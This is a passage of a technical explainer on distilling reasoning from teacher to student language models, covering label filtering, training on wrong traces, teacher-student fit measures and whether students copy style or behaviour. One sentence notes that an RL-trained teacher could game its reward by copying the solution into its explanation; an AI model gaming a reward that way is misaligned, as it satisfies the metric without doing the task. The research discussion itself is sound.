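A filter also changes which problems the student trains on. Suppose the teacher writes one label for each of 1,000 easy problems, which it solves 70% of the time, and 1,000 hard ones, which it solves 20% of the time. The filter from the purity table keeps 695 easy labels and 270 hard ones, so the hard share drops from 50% to 28%, but hard problems account for 80 of the 110 bad labels that pass.

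Filtering removes some problems entirely. When Deng and colleagues built their training sets, they dropped every problem without a correct solution in 16 attempts. The model they sampled nearly always failed on about 18% of the problems.

Training on hard problems helps the student. Guha and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini answer each maths question and kept the questions that drew the longest answers, a rough way to find hard ones. With the same number of labels, this raised the student's maths score from 56.6% to 66.0%. None of their answer filters came close to that gain, and a correctness filter that removes hard problems loses part of it.

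Long traces tend to come from hard problems, so correctness filters also remove long traces. In *Hint Tuning*, the standard deviation of trace length was about 36,300 tokens in the full set and 8,300 in the correct-only set. Fan and colleagues attribute the correct-only set's weaker result to the loss of long, exploratory traces.

Removing long traces can lower the student's score. Guha and colleagues began with 12,000 traces averaging about 11,600 tokens, and the student trained on them scored 51.4% on average across four tests. The score fell to 42.3% when they dropped every trace over 8,192 tokens, and to 34.2% when they lowered the limit to 2,048 tokens. The filtered sets were also smaller, so length doesn't explain all of the loss.

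Capping the number of labels per problem stops easy problems from dominating the set, but problems the teacher never solves still have no labels.

### Using the wrong traces

A developer can use wrong traces in labels that show a mistake being corrected, instead of discarding them. Deng and colleagues join one or more wrong attempts to a correct one, with a short reflection prompt in between. For the apple problem, such a label might read "23 − 8 = 16, and 16 + 6 = 22. Let me check that. 23 − 8 = 15, and 15 + 6 = 21."

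The number of wrong attempts in a label is

k = min(k_max, ⌊α r u⌋),

where r is the share of the teacher's attempts that failed, u is the number of different wrong answers, α is a constant that the developer chooses, and the brackets mean rounding down. With α = 1, a problem on which half the attempts fail, with four different wrong answers, gets two wrong attempts unless k_max is lower. A problem that the teacher always solves gets none.

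Deng and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on the same problems and the same correct traces. With 15,000 problems, the average score on six maths tests rose by 6.1 points for one student and 3.0 for another. With about 100,000, the gains were roughly 3 and 2 points. The combined labels are longer, so the students also trained on more text. But variety among the wrong attempts mattered even when their number was the same. One student scored 43.2% on a maths benchmark when the wrong attempts reached different answers, and 40.7% when they all reached the most common wrong answer.

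The drawback is that the student also learns to imitate the wrong attempts, so it may use extra tokens making mistakes and then correcting them. As Deng and colleagues raised the limit from one wrong attempt to four, the student's average response on the same benchmark grew from 912 to 1,173 tokens, but its accuracy also rose from 39.6% to 44.2%.

Alternatively, a developer can train the student to make wrong traces less probable. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter student on 78,000 correct traces from an open dataset. They then used 53,000 problems for which they had both a correct trace, y⁺, and a wrong one, y⁻. For each pair, the loss is

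−log p(y⁺|x) / |y⁺| + α log p(y⁻|x) / |y⁻|,

where |y| is the length of a trace in tokens and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0, this is ordinary SFT with a length adjustment. The penalty raised the student's average score on five benchmarks from 45.8% to 49.5%. The gain is unlikely to come just from training for longer, because the student's progress on correct traces had already levelled off.

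The penalty is risky because it has no lower limit, so the student can always reduce the loss by making the wrong trace even less probable. A wrong trace usually shares many phrases and steps with a correct one, so this can make the correct trace less probable too. When Xu and colleagues used a related method, a student reached about 80.9% on MATH-500 and then collapsed as the probabilities of correct and wrong traces fell together. Setting α below 1 makes such a collapse less likely.

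A filter's mistakes also do more harm when rejected labels become negative examples. Xu and colleagues counted a trace as correct only if a judging model and an answer-matching program both accepted it. This makes the correct set purer, but a correct trace counts as wrong if either check mistakenly rejects it. These false rejections do the most harm on easy problems, as the last column of the purity table shows. If 95% of the teacher's labels are good, about half of the rejected ones are good too, and the student learns to avoid them.

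Mahdavi and colleagues repair wrong traces instead. When the teacher's solution fails, Gemini cuts the trace back to its last useful paragraph and inserts a hint in the teacher's style, and the teacher continues from there. If the teacher gets no further, the next hint is stronger. Hints range from naming the next goal to carrying out the next step. The teacher often failed to use the hints at first, so the developers prevented it from ending its reasoning or writing words such as "Wait" for 200 tokens after each hint.

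The repair procedure produced accepted labels for 2,130 of 2,500 problems, including many that filtering would have dropped, since the teacher had solved only 768 without help. After 121 defective labels were removed, a four-billion-parameter student trained on the rest scored 64.4% on the competition problems, compared with 59.9% for a student trained only on the unaided solutions. As with answer-visible labels, the student trained on repaired labels picked up traces of the help. It wrote hint-like passages in 30.5% of its proof attempts, although it had no tutor.

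### Filters aimed at a known defect

Mahdavi and colleagues found those 121 labels with a narrower filter. They had a record of how each label was made, so they could look for specific faults. In 98 labels, a step that shortened overlong traces had damaged the text. In 18, part of the reasoning had spilled into the final solution. A few others solved the wrong problem. They predicted that removing these labels would mainly improve the student's best proofs.

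Removing the 121 labels cut the set by only 6%, but the number of near-complete proofs rose from 25 to 41, and the score on competition problems rose from 61.5% to 64.4%. The average proof score fell slightly, from 1.21 to 1.15 out of 7, so the benefit was concentrated among the best proofs, as predicted. The amount of data can't explain the gains, because the filtered set was smaller. Luck may explain some of the gains, because all 41 near-complete proofs came from six problems and there was no comparison with removing the same number of labels at random.

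They then removed another 219 labels in which the teacher had received the strongest hints and still made no progress. They expected these labels to teach the student to continue without making progress. This time the number of near-complete proofs hardly changed, rising from 41 to 45, and the score on competition problems stayed about the same. But the student ended 927 of its 1,440 proof attempts on its own, up from 820.

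The filter that deleted "ground truth is" from the medical traces also targeted a known defect, and it too improved the student. Both projects first identified what was wrong with the labels. A general correctness check would have missed these faults, since all 2,130 repaired labels had already passed the judge.

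## Why can a stronger teacher produce a weaker student?

Even a perfect filter would only confirm that the labels are good solutions, not that a particular student can learn from them, and the best problem-solver may not write the best labels. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang et al., 2026), a successor to OpenThoughts, compared five teachers on the same mix of computer tasks. The researchers collected 10,000 runs from each teacher, fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on each set, and tested the students on three benchmarks.

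| Teacher | Student's score on software repairs (%) | Student's score on OpenThoughts-TBLite (%) | Student's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 |
| GLM 5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 |
| GLM 4.6 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 |

Of the five teachers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on these benchmarks but produced the weakest student. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks, and each student tried each task three times. GLM 4.7's student succeeded 23 times and GPT-5.3-Codex's student 10 times, a gap of about five percentage points. That gap alone would be weak evidence, but the GPT-5.3-Codex student also came last on the other two tests. The top ranking is less certain, because Raoof and colleagues rank GLM 4.7 first on a standardised score, while Kimi K2.5's student has the higher plain average.

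Guha and colleagues found a milder case a year earlier. DeepSeek-R1 outscores QwQ-32B by 9 points on one coding test and by 23 on a set of science and maths questions. Yet Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.6% in maths after training on QwQ-32B's maths labels and 64.8% after training on R1's. With code labels, the student trained on QwQ-32B's led by 2.3 points on coding tests. QwQ-32B and the student come from the same developer, which may have made QwQ-32B's text easier for the student to learn from.

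Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested 11 teachers with each of five students, using the same 5,000 maths problems. GPT-OSS-120B scored 88.3% on the tests and Qwen-3-8B scored 82.5%, but a three-billion-parameter student scored 22.9% when taught by GPT-OSS-120B and 34.2% when taught by Qwen-3-8B. Teacher and student scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.23, where 1 would mean that better teachers always produced better students. The share of a teacher's labels with correct answers was only slightly more predictive, at 0.33. A strong teacher and a high rate of correct answers therefore don't guarantee that a set of labels will be useful to a given student.

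### Four possible causes

A stronger teacher can produce a weaker student because students imitate imperfectly, and some correct labels are harder to learn from than others. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this difference.

The teacher's steps may be too large for the student. A label for the apple problem could go straight from the question to "23 − 8 + 6 = 21", which is correct but gives a weak student little help. Such a step shows up in data as a point where the student fails if it continues from just before the step but succeeds if it continues from just after.

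Some tokens in the teacher's labels may be very improbable for the student. A token with a student probability of 0.01 adds as much to the loss as about 460 tokens with a probability of 0.99. The gradient with respect to the token's logit is also larger, because its size is 1 − p. A few such tokens can dominate an update. *In Their Own Words* (2025) calls them the critical bottleneck in transferring reasoning. A developer can check for them before fine-tuning by running the student over the labels and counting the tokens it gives a probability below 1%.

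The teacher may also leave reasoning out. Jiang, Lu and colleagues observe in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* that strong reasoning models can solve hard problems with much of the reasoning implicit, while weaker models collapse when it isn't written out. Wang (2026) points out in *TraceForge* that the strongest commercial models now return only an answer or a short summary and hide the full trace. If omitted reasoning is the problem, the labels should contain lines that don't follow from anything written, and adding the missing lines should improve the student. Omission could explain GPT-5.3-Codex's poor result, but the teachers in that comparison differed in many ways at once.

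Finally, the teacher's style may be unfamiliar to the student. Researchers can test this by keeping the problems, answers and steps fixed and changing only the wording. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that training on long traces or a large teacher's traces mostly changed how highly the student ranked words such as "wait", "But" and "Let", so much of what it learned was evidently style.

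A skipped step and an odd turn of phrase both make the next token improbable, so we can't distinguish these causes by counting improbable tokens.

### Small students and long traces

Li, Yue and colleagues made two comparisons using the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a competition-style dataset. The first compared short traces from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with long, reflective ones from QwQ-32B-Preview. The second compared a 3-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one. The table gives each Qwen2.5 student's average score on five maths tests.

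| Student's parameters | Short traces (%) | Long traces (%) | Small teacher (%) | Large teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Long traces were worse for students of up to three billion parameters and better for larger ones. Llama students showed the same pattern. The evidence against large teachers is weaker, because only the smallest student in each family lost more than a point with them. The effect of student size may also partly reflect knowledge, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths lost much less from long traces than the general model of the same size.

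*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) reused this code and data and also compared each student with its own score before training, which the original experiment had not done. In most cases, training had made the student worse. The original experiment had therefore mostly compared how much training harmed each student, which is a poor guide for a developer who would only train a student they expected to improve.

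The original experiment had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved. This isolates the quality of the traces but removes a stronger teacher's main advantage, its ability to label more problems. Kajitsuka and colleagues restored that advantage and moved to 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied reasoning benchmark. The teachers outscored the students on these tasks by more than 30 points on average. In the comparison of large and small teachers, training helped consistently on 11 tasks, and on eight of these the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher. In the comparison of long and short traces, the same pattern appeared on only two of ten tasks.

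So a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student, but this is not a general rule, and the case against long traces has held up worst. Where the two teachers differed greatly in ability, students of every size did as well or better with the stronger one. On the two clearest tasks, the stronger teacher had supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct labels, and its advantage largely disappeared when Kajitsuka and colleagues again kept only problems that both teachers had solved. A stronger teacher seems to help mostly through the problems that only it can solve. Raoof and colleagues gave every teacher the same number of runs, which removed some of that benefit. Most of the BIG-Bench Hard results come from one training run and about 100 test questions per task, so the results on individual tasks could easily reverse if the experiment were repeated.

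### Rank and surprisal

The simplest measure of fit is surprisal, which is the SFT loss on each token, −log p, before any training. The labels with the lowest surprisal aren't necessarily the best, because a student learns little from a label it could have written itself. Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.6% after training on traces from the teacher Magistral-Small, which had an average surprisal of 0.55, and 42.7% after training on traces from GPT-OSS-20B, which averaged 1.36. It scored highest, at 52.0%, with traces from Qwen-3-8B, which averaged 0.65.

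Yang and colleagues combine surprisal with rank, the token's position when the student's predictions are sorted from most to least probable. Their rank-surprisal ratio for a trace is

RSR = Σ min(rank_t, 100) / Σ (−log p_t),

with both sums over the tokens of the trace. Lower is better. A good trace contains tokens that the student would seldom choose (high surprisal) but that are still among its leading candidates (low rank). Three invented traces illustrate this. In each, the student ranks at least 80% of the tokens first, with a probability of 0.7.

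| The other 20% of tokens | Average rank | Average surprisal | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also rank 1, probability 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Rank 2, probability 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 1.6 |
| Rank 50, probability 0.001 | 10.8 | 1.67 | 6.5 |

The first trace is too familiar and the third is too strange. Dividing one sum by the other also prevents tokens that the student is almost sure of from dominating the result, as they would in a plain average of token ratios. Such a token has a surprisal near zero, so its own ratio is very large.

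Across the 11 teachers, the ratio's rank correlation with the student's final score averaged 0.86 in absolute value, against 0.49 for surprisal alone and 0.59 for rank alone. The correlation falls to 0.70 if the cap is 50 instead of 100, and to 0.82 if it is 500. Yang and colleagues report the best of these settings, so the correlation may be somewhat lower than 0.86 on new data.

Their selection experiment is more persuasive. For each problem they had 33 traces, three from each teacher, and kept the one with the lowest ratio for the student being trained. This beat random choice by 6 to 8 points for all five students, and for four of them it beat the best single teacher. The result for choosing a whole teacher from 200 sample traces is less impressive than it first appears. Selecting by the ratio from six candidates gave Qwen-3-30B-Thinking for every student, which was the best choice for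 three of the five. That teacher also had the highest test score, so choosing the strongest candidate would have given the same result.

The formula doesn't measure whether a trace is correct. The deliberately flawed traces in *Shape of Thought* were almost as predictable to the student as correct ones, so a ratio based on the student's predictions can't replace checking the content.

An average over a whole trace can also hide one hard step. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) have the teacher correct a mistake that the student made. They score only the first eight sentences after the mistake, by the student's average log-probability per token. Later sentences follow from a context that is already correct, so the student assigns them high probability in almost any version, and including them would make the versions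 harder to compare.

### Finishing a solution from the middle

Prefix recovery tests the student's behaviour instead of its probabilities. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, show the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and let it write the rest, four times for each length. The score for student s and solution y is

R_s(y) = (1/12) Σ_f Σ_k V(first fraction f of y, followed by the student's k-th continuation),

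where V is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Failure at 25% with success at 75% points to a difficult step in between. Failure at every length suggests that the student can't use this solution at all, even though it is correct.

On the same 1,000 solutions, average recovery rose with the size of the Qwen3 student, from 71.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 85.5% at 1.7 billion and 91.9% at 4 billion. Half of the solutions were "fragile" for the smallest student and half were "robust". That student's recovery rates on the two halves differed by 66 percentage points after a 25% prefix and by 23 after a 75% prefix. Recovery on the fragile half rose from 48.0% for the smallest student to 84.8% for the largest. Some of that rise may be chance, since a solution can look fragile after a few unlucky attempts.

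High recovery is ambiguous because the student may be able to solve the problem without help. The score should be compared with the student's success rate from the question alone, and the student probably has little to learn from a solution that doesn't raise that rate. The study's training experiments compare ordinary SFT with a loss that matches the teacher's full set of token probabilities, which is a slightly different question from which labels to keep. Matching the probabilities gained 15.8 points over SFT on fragile solutions and 8.8 on stable ones. So when the student struggles to follow a solution, the teacher's probabilities for alternative tokens carry useful information that a single text leaves out.

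### Adapting the labels to the student

The simplest remedy is to mix datasets. Li, Yue and colleagues gave a three-billion-parameter Qwen student one long trace for every four short ones, and its average score was 45.9%, compared with 43.4% for short traces alone. Mixing large- and small-teacher traces in the same proportion gave 45.8%, compared with 39.7% for the large teacher alone. However, *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites work in which even a small amount of long-trace data sharply degraded small students. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that one earlier remedy for the capacity gap had looked effective largely because its training settings made fewer updates to the student.

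Wang tried to change only the style of the reasoning. He gave a generator trained on traces from the Qwen family a problem and the answer from Anthropic's Fable 5, and had it write new reasoning leading to that answer. Qwen3.5-9B-Base was then trained on 5,000 examples with either the original or the rewritten reasoning. At the final checkpoint, the model trained on rewritten reasoning scored 68.3% on one set of short programming problems and 59.5% on another, compared with 64.6% and 52.4% for the model trained on the original reasoning.

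Each result comes from a single run, and the student trained on the original traces was unstable, dropping to 33.5% on the first test before recovering. If we compare each student's best checkpoint instead, the gains shrink to about two points on both tests. Familiar style also can't be the whole explanation, because traces and answers from Qwen3.8-Max, written in the family's own style, produced a much worse student, which scored 47.0% and 24.6%. Wang, who also promotes a paid service for rewritten traces, acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate style from other differences.

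A more direct approach lets the student reject tokens as the teacher writes. *In Their Own Words* describes a method that keeps each token the teacher proposes only if the student gives it at least a set probability. Otherwise the student's own token replaces it, and the teacher continues from there. *Reasoning Traces Tailored for Small Models*, a summary of this work, reports that training Qwen3-0.6B directly on a set of long traces cut its average accuracy by 20.5%, while jointly written traces raised it by 4.9%. Only 180 of the joint traces were complete solutions. For most of the other problems, the student trained on just the first 128 tokens.

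A revised version of the method raised the same student's average on seven benchmarks from 24.6% to 29.7%. Neither discarding difficult traces nor leaving improbable tokens out of the loss worked as well. Masking a token may help less because the student still trains on a continuation that depends on it. The method's traces each suit only one student, however. Those made for Qwen3-0.6B did not transfer to Qwen3-1.7B, and repeating the procedure on the same student made it worse. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) has each model check the other's tokens. The student writes until it produces a token outside the teacher's top few candidates, and the teacher then writes until it produces one among the student's top few.

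Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, train the teacher itself to explain. Their seven-billion-parameter teacher sees both the problem and its solution and writes the reasoning that connects them. RL rewards it with

r = S − λD.

S measures how well the explanation prepares the student for the solution. It is the average log-probability the student assigns to the solution's tokens after reading the explanation, plus a weighted term for the least probable token. D is the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions, made with access to the solution, and the student's, made without it. It combines the average over the explanation's tokens with a weighted term for the largest value, and λ sets the weight of D in the reward. Without D, the teacher could earn a high reward by copying the solution into the explanation. D also discourages the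 kind of hindsight that spoiled the medical traces, because a student that sees only the question would assign a low probability to a phrase such as "the ground truth is".

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 39.2% on three tests of maths and science before training. It reached 46.6% after training on 17,000 traces from the far larger DeepSeek-R1, which another model had tidied up, and 49.5% after training on the small teacher's raw explanations. When the two sets were used as cold starts, the student scored 48.3% and 50.5%, respectively, after RL. The small teacher's lead after RL depends on three extra competition problems out of 30, and the R1-trained student scored higher on science. The small teacher had a clearer advantage over an ordinary teacher of similar size, a seven-billion-parameter model trained by RL to solve problems. With cold-start traces from that model, the student ended at 38.6%,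 slightly below its score before training.

### Choosing a teacher

Before making thousands of labels, a developer can compare candidate teachers on a small scale. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest first checking that the student has something to learn from the task. Training was usually worthwhile on tasks where the teachers outscored the student by over 30 points, but unreliable on three tasks where the gap was 20 to 30 points. If one candidate then solves many more problems than the others, it is the natural first choice. If the candidates are close, measures of fit become more useful. One such measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, needs only one pass of the student over a couple of hundred traces.

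A training trial is slower but measures the outcome directly. Each comparison by Raoof and colleagues used 10,000 runs and an eight-billion-parameter student, and took 160 GPU-hours. The trial should include the untrained student as a baseline and, for a cold start, a short period of RL.

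## When does a student copy the teacher's style without its behaviour?

A student can raise its benchmark score and write much like its teacher without responding to problems the way the teacher does. Style consists of visible features of the text, such as length, tone, lists and how often "wait" appears. Behaviour is how the output changes when the difficulty, the evidence or the stakes change. An evaluator can measure style from any set of outputs, but needs at least two prompts that differ in one respect to measure behaviour.

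Suppose a teacher writes 4 lines about a shop that makes one sale and 26 lines about a shop with a dozen sales and deliveries. A student that writes 15 lines about each matches the teacher's average length but doesn't write more when more happens, as the teacher does. Or suppose the teacher double-checks drug doses but not quiz answers. If the student writes "let me double-check" equally often for both, it has copied the phrase but hasn't learned when to use it.

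### Why the loss can miss the difference

The SFT loss depends only on the probabilities the student gives to the labels for the training prompts. Two students that give these labels the same probabilities have the same loss, however differently they respond to other prompts.

Suppose each training question comes with a research paper that contains the answer. One student reads the paper, and another answers from memory instead. If memory and paper agree on every training question, both students can fit the labels equally well. Their answers differ only when the paper contradicts memory, and no label covers that case. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* and test what happens in practice. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter student on a larger model's traces about research papers, keeping only traces with correct answers. For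 the test, they edited one fact in each paper so that it supported a different answer.

| Student | Correct on original papers (%) | Correct on edited papers (%) | Keeps the old answer after the edit (%) | Declines to answer when the evidence is missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 22.0 |
| Trained on answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 19.2 |
| Trained on traces and answers | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 16.0 |

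The fourth column counts only questions that the model got right on the original paper, so each row covers a slightly different set. Training on traces made the student more accurate on the original papers but less responsive to their content. The answer filter couldn't prevent this, because every label was right for its own paper. One remedy is to pair each question with two versions of the paper that support different answers, since a student that ignores the paper can't get both right. Xu and colleagues tried this in on-policy distillation, where the problem was worse, and the share of old answers that the student kept fell from 35.8% to 25.9%.

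Labels can also contain information about behaviour that barely affects the loss. Suppose a student ends its trace with probability 0.001 at every token, regardless of the problem, so its traces average 1,000 tokens. On a 1,000-token label, this stopping rule contributes about 7.9 nats to the loss, of which 6.9 come from the last token. If the student's loss averages 0.4 nats per token, the total for the label is about 400 nats, so perfect timing would lower the loss by only 2%.

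### The 2023 warning

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs and reported that the resulting models nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Its broad training set came mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

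About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 20% to 15% after imitation, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Adding more conversations barely improved scores on any benchmark, but scores rose steadily with the size of the starting model.

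Gudibande and colleagues measured style by comparing each imitator's answer with one of ChatGPT's, using a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt as a rough upper limit. When ChatGPT's first answer contained a list, its second did too 83% of the time. The model being trained also wrote a list in 13% of those cases before imitation training, and in 81% after the most training. GPT-4 judged 57% of the model's answers authoritative in tone before imitation training, and 99% after the smallest amount. One imitator explained a reinforcement learning algorithm with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was wrong throughout.

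Imitation worked better when the labels covered the kind of question in the test. After training on 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 27% on Natural Questions, which closed almost two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. Format may explain some of the gains and losses, because the test requires an exact match with a short answer, which short training answers encourage and chatty ones don't. Gudibande and colleagues attribute some of the losses to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

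### What reasoning traces changed

In reasoning distillation, unlike this early imitation, the labels contain worked solutions. Developers also usually judge the student by answers that a program can check, so a confident tone can't inflate the score. Students have made real gains by that standard. Hu, Lu and colleagues, in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, report notable improvements in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples.

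Students still copy the style closely. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a distilled model used human-sounding words and logical connectors much as its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, did. In reasoning, though, the style itself may be useful, because a student that has written "let me check that" can then actually check. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) trained students on synthetic traces built to reproduce the stylistic patterns of real ones, and these students did about as well as students trained on the real traces. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which damaged content did less harm than damaged structure. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) still treats whether SFT teaches new reasoning or mainly its surface forms as a central question.

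### Does the student think longer about harder problems?

One way to look for behaviour behind the style is to check which problems the student writes longer traces for. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues reported that models trained by RL write longer traces for problems that take people longer to solve. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, asked whether this pattern remains after distillation. "Hán Dān Xué Bù" is a Chinese idiom about someone who copies the way people walk in Handan and forgets how to walk.

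The study tested 14 models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, six students that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and six instruction-tuned models of the same sizes and families. The six tasks were arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, logical consistency, relational reasoning and everyday causal judgements. For each problem, the study compared the length of the model's reasoning with the time people needed. It also standardised the lengths within each task and compared which problems received relatively long traces from each model.

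| Models | Correlation of length with human response time | Correlation with R1's pattern of lengths | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | – | 97.2 |
| Six students of R1 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 90.0 |
| Six instruction-tuned models | 0.53 | 0.39 | 85.7 |

The students wrote about as much as R1 on average, but their lengths varied differently across problems. Those lengths tracked human response time less well than R1's (p = 0.044) or the instruction-tuned models' (p = 0.011). The students' pattern also resembled R1's slightly less than the instruction-tuned models' pattern did, although this difference could be chance (p = 0.09).

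Hu and colleagues explain the drop in correlation with a "Linear Inflation Law", by which a student multiplies the length of its earlier answers by about 2.44 whatever the problem. But the 2.44 comes from a regression on average tokens divided by accuracy, which shows that the students used more tokens per correct answer overall, not that their answers to easy and hard problems grew by the same factor. A uniform factor also couldn't explain the drop, because the correlation uses the logarithm of length. Multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same constant to every logarithm and leaves the correlation unchanged, so the students must have changed which problems get the longer traces.

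The accuracy column is also evidence against pure mimicry, because all six students were more accurate than their instruction-tuned counterparts. The largest gain was on syllogisms, where mean accuracy rose from 83.9% to 96.4%, and the smallest student solved 26 of 32 problems while its counterpart solved 16. Either the students learned more than a style of writing, or the style itself helps them reason. A student can waste tokens on an easy problem and still answer it correctly.

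The instruction-tuned models are an imperfect baseline. Hu and colleagues label them "pre-distillation", but DeepSeek started most of its students from raw pre-trained models, so the comparison is mostly between related models rather than one model before and after training. The measurements also differ slightly, because Hu and colleagues counted only the tagged reasoning for the students but the whole response for the instruction-tuned models.

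Human response time is a debatable benchmark too. People slow down for reasons that don't apply to a language model, such as having to hold a long list of relations in memory. On the relational problems, people scored 72.1% and R1 scored 94.2%, so the same items probably aren't hard for both. Critics of the original finding, including Vankov and colleagues, have argued that trace length may not reflect real computation, and de Varda and colleagues have replied that it follows established measures of difficulty. A developer who wants a student to spend effort sensibly could instead compare the student's trace length on each problem with its failure rate on that problem, which requires no human data.

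### Agents that copy the routine

With agents, researchers can compare actions as well as words. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) scores distilled agents separately on their wording, their structure, and how well their reasoning matches their actions. The best-documented pair is Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its student SWE-agent-LM-32B, which learned to fix software bugs by imitating 5,016 successful runs.

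The student took on its teacher's habits. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared how often agents used each type of action, on a scale from 0 (identical proportions) to 1 (no overlap). Student and teacher were 0.25 apart, while models from the same family but different generations were 0.52 apart. The student and teacher were also both unusually likely to create a file and run a test straight afterwards. But their resemblance was almost unrelated to success. By another measure of shared actions, the student's successful runs scored 0.204 and its failed runs 0.193. Oderinwale suggests that closer mimicry could raise the success rate, but a gap of 0.01 is very weak support for that.

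The student's behaviour differs from the teacher's when the work goes badly. *SWE-smith* (2025), which introduced the student, reports that more than 25% of its runs contained the same type of action at least ten times in a row, compared with under 4% of the teacher's. Typically the student paged through a file instead of searching it. Runs with this much repetition failed 89% of the time. In 53% of the student's failures, the run hit a limit on cost or steps, which rarely happened to the teacher.

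The student and teacher performed similarly when the work went well. On tasks that both solved, the student took 24.8 steps and the teacher 25.6. When the student ended a run itself, its fix was right 60% of the time, against 63% for the teacher, although those runs probably involved easier tasks. Over the whole benchmark, however, the student solved 40.2% of tasks and the teacher 58.2%. The training data may explain this, because successful runs show the routine many times but contain few examples of what the teacher does when it is stuck. Blocking the repetition from outside didn't raise the student's success rate, so the loops look like a symptom of being stuck rather than its cause.

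In another experiment in *SWE-smith*, a student copied a habit without the condition that justified it. Some of the teacher's bug reports included a test that exposed the bug, so the teacher had less need to write a script to reproduce it, and its labels were sensible for the reports it received. A seven-billion-parameter student trained on those runs tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of 500 evaluation tasks, even though those reports included no such test. A student trained on runs from ordinary bug reports tried in 379.

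### Imitated reflection

Style and behaviour are easiest to confuse in the reflective parts of a reasoning trace. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT or RL?* that SFT gives vision-language models, which take images as well as text, "pseudo aha moments", phrases such as "wait" or "I should check" that lead to no real correction. A three-billion-parameter model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.8% to 21.3% after it was trained on 55,000 traces with such phrases.

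Imitated reflection may not be the cause of this large fall. Chen and colleagues also trained the model on 25,000 traces selected to exclude these phrases, and its score fell just as far, to 21.6%. With 126,000 such traces, it fell to 12.7%.

The way the labels were made may also explain this. DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, can't see images, so it reasoned from a detailed caption that another model had written, sometimes with extra information from the original dataset. A third model then removed mentions of the caption. The student received only the image, yet had to imitate reasoning about a caption it never saw. The medical labels whose teacher knew the diagnosis had the same flaw.

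Counting reflective phrases is no better a test here than in the earlier experiments, since models that Chen and colleagues trained by RL alone also wrote them. It is more useful to compare how often the phrases follow wrong lines and correct ones. If a student writes "wait" after 20% of each, the word carries no information about errors. If it writes "wait" after 60% of wrong lines and 5% of correct ones, it is detecting some of its mistakes. A second measure is how often the passage after "wait" turns a wrong answer into a right one, and how often it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

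### Disturbing the trace

Researchers can also cut the trace short, delete steps, or insert a mistake, then let the student continue to see whether the change affects the answer. In the apple problem, an evaluator might put "23 − 8 = 16" into the student's trace. If the student then answers 22, it is relying on what is written. An answer of 21 is ambiguous because the student may have ignored the line or corrected the mistake, so the evaluator has to read the continuation to find out. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors in this way and concludes that how much the trace matters depends on the difficulty of the task.

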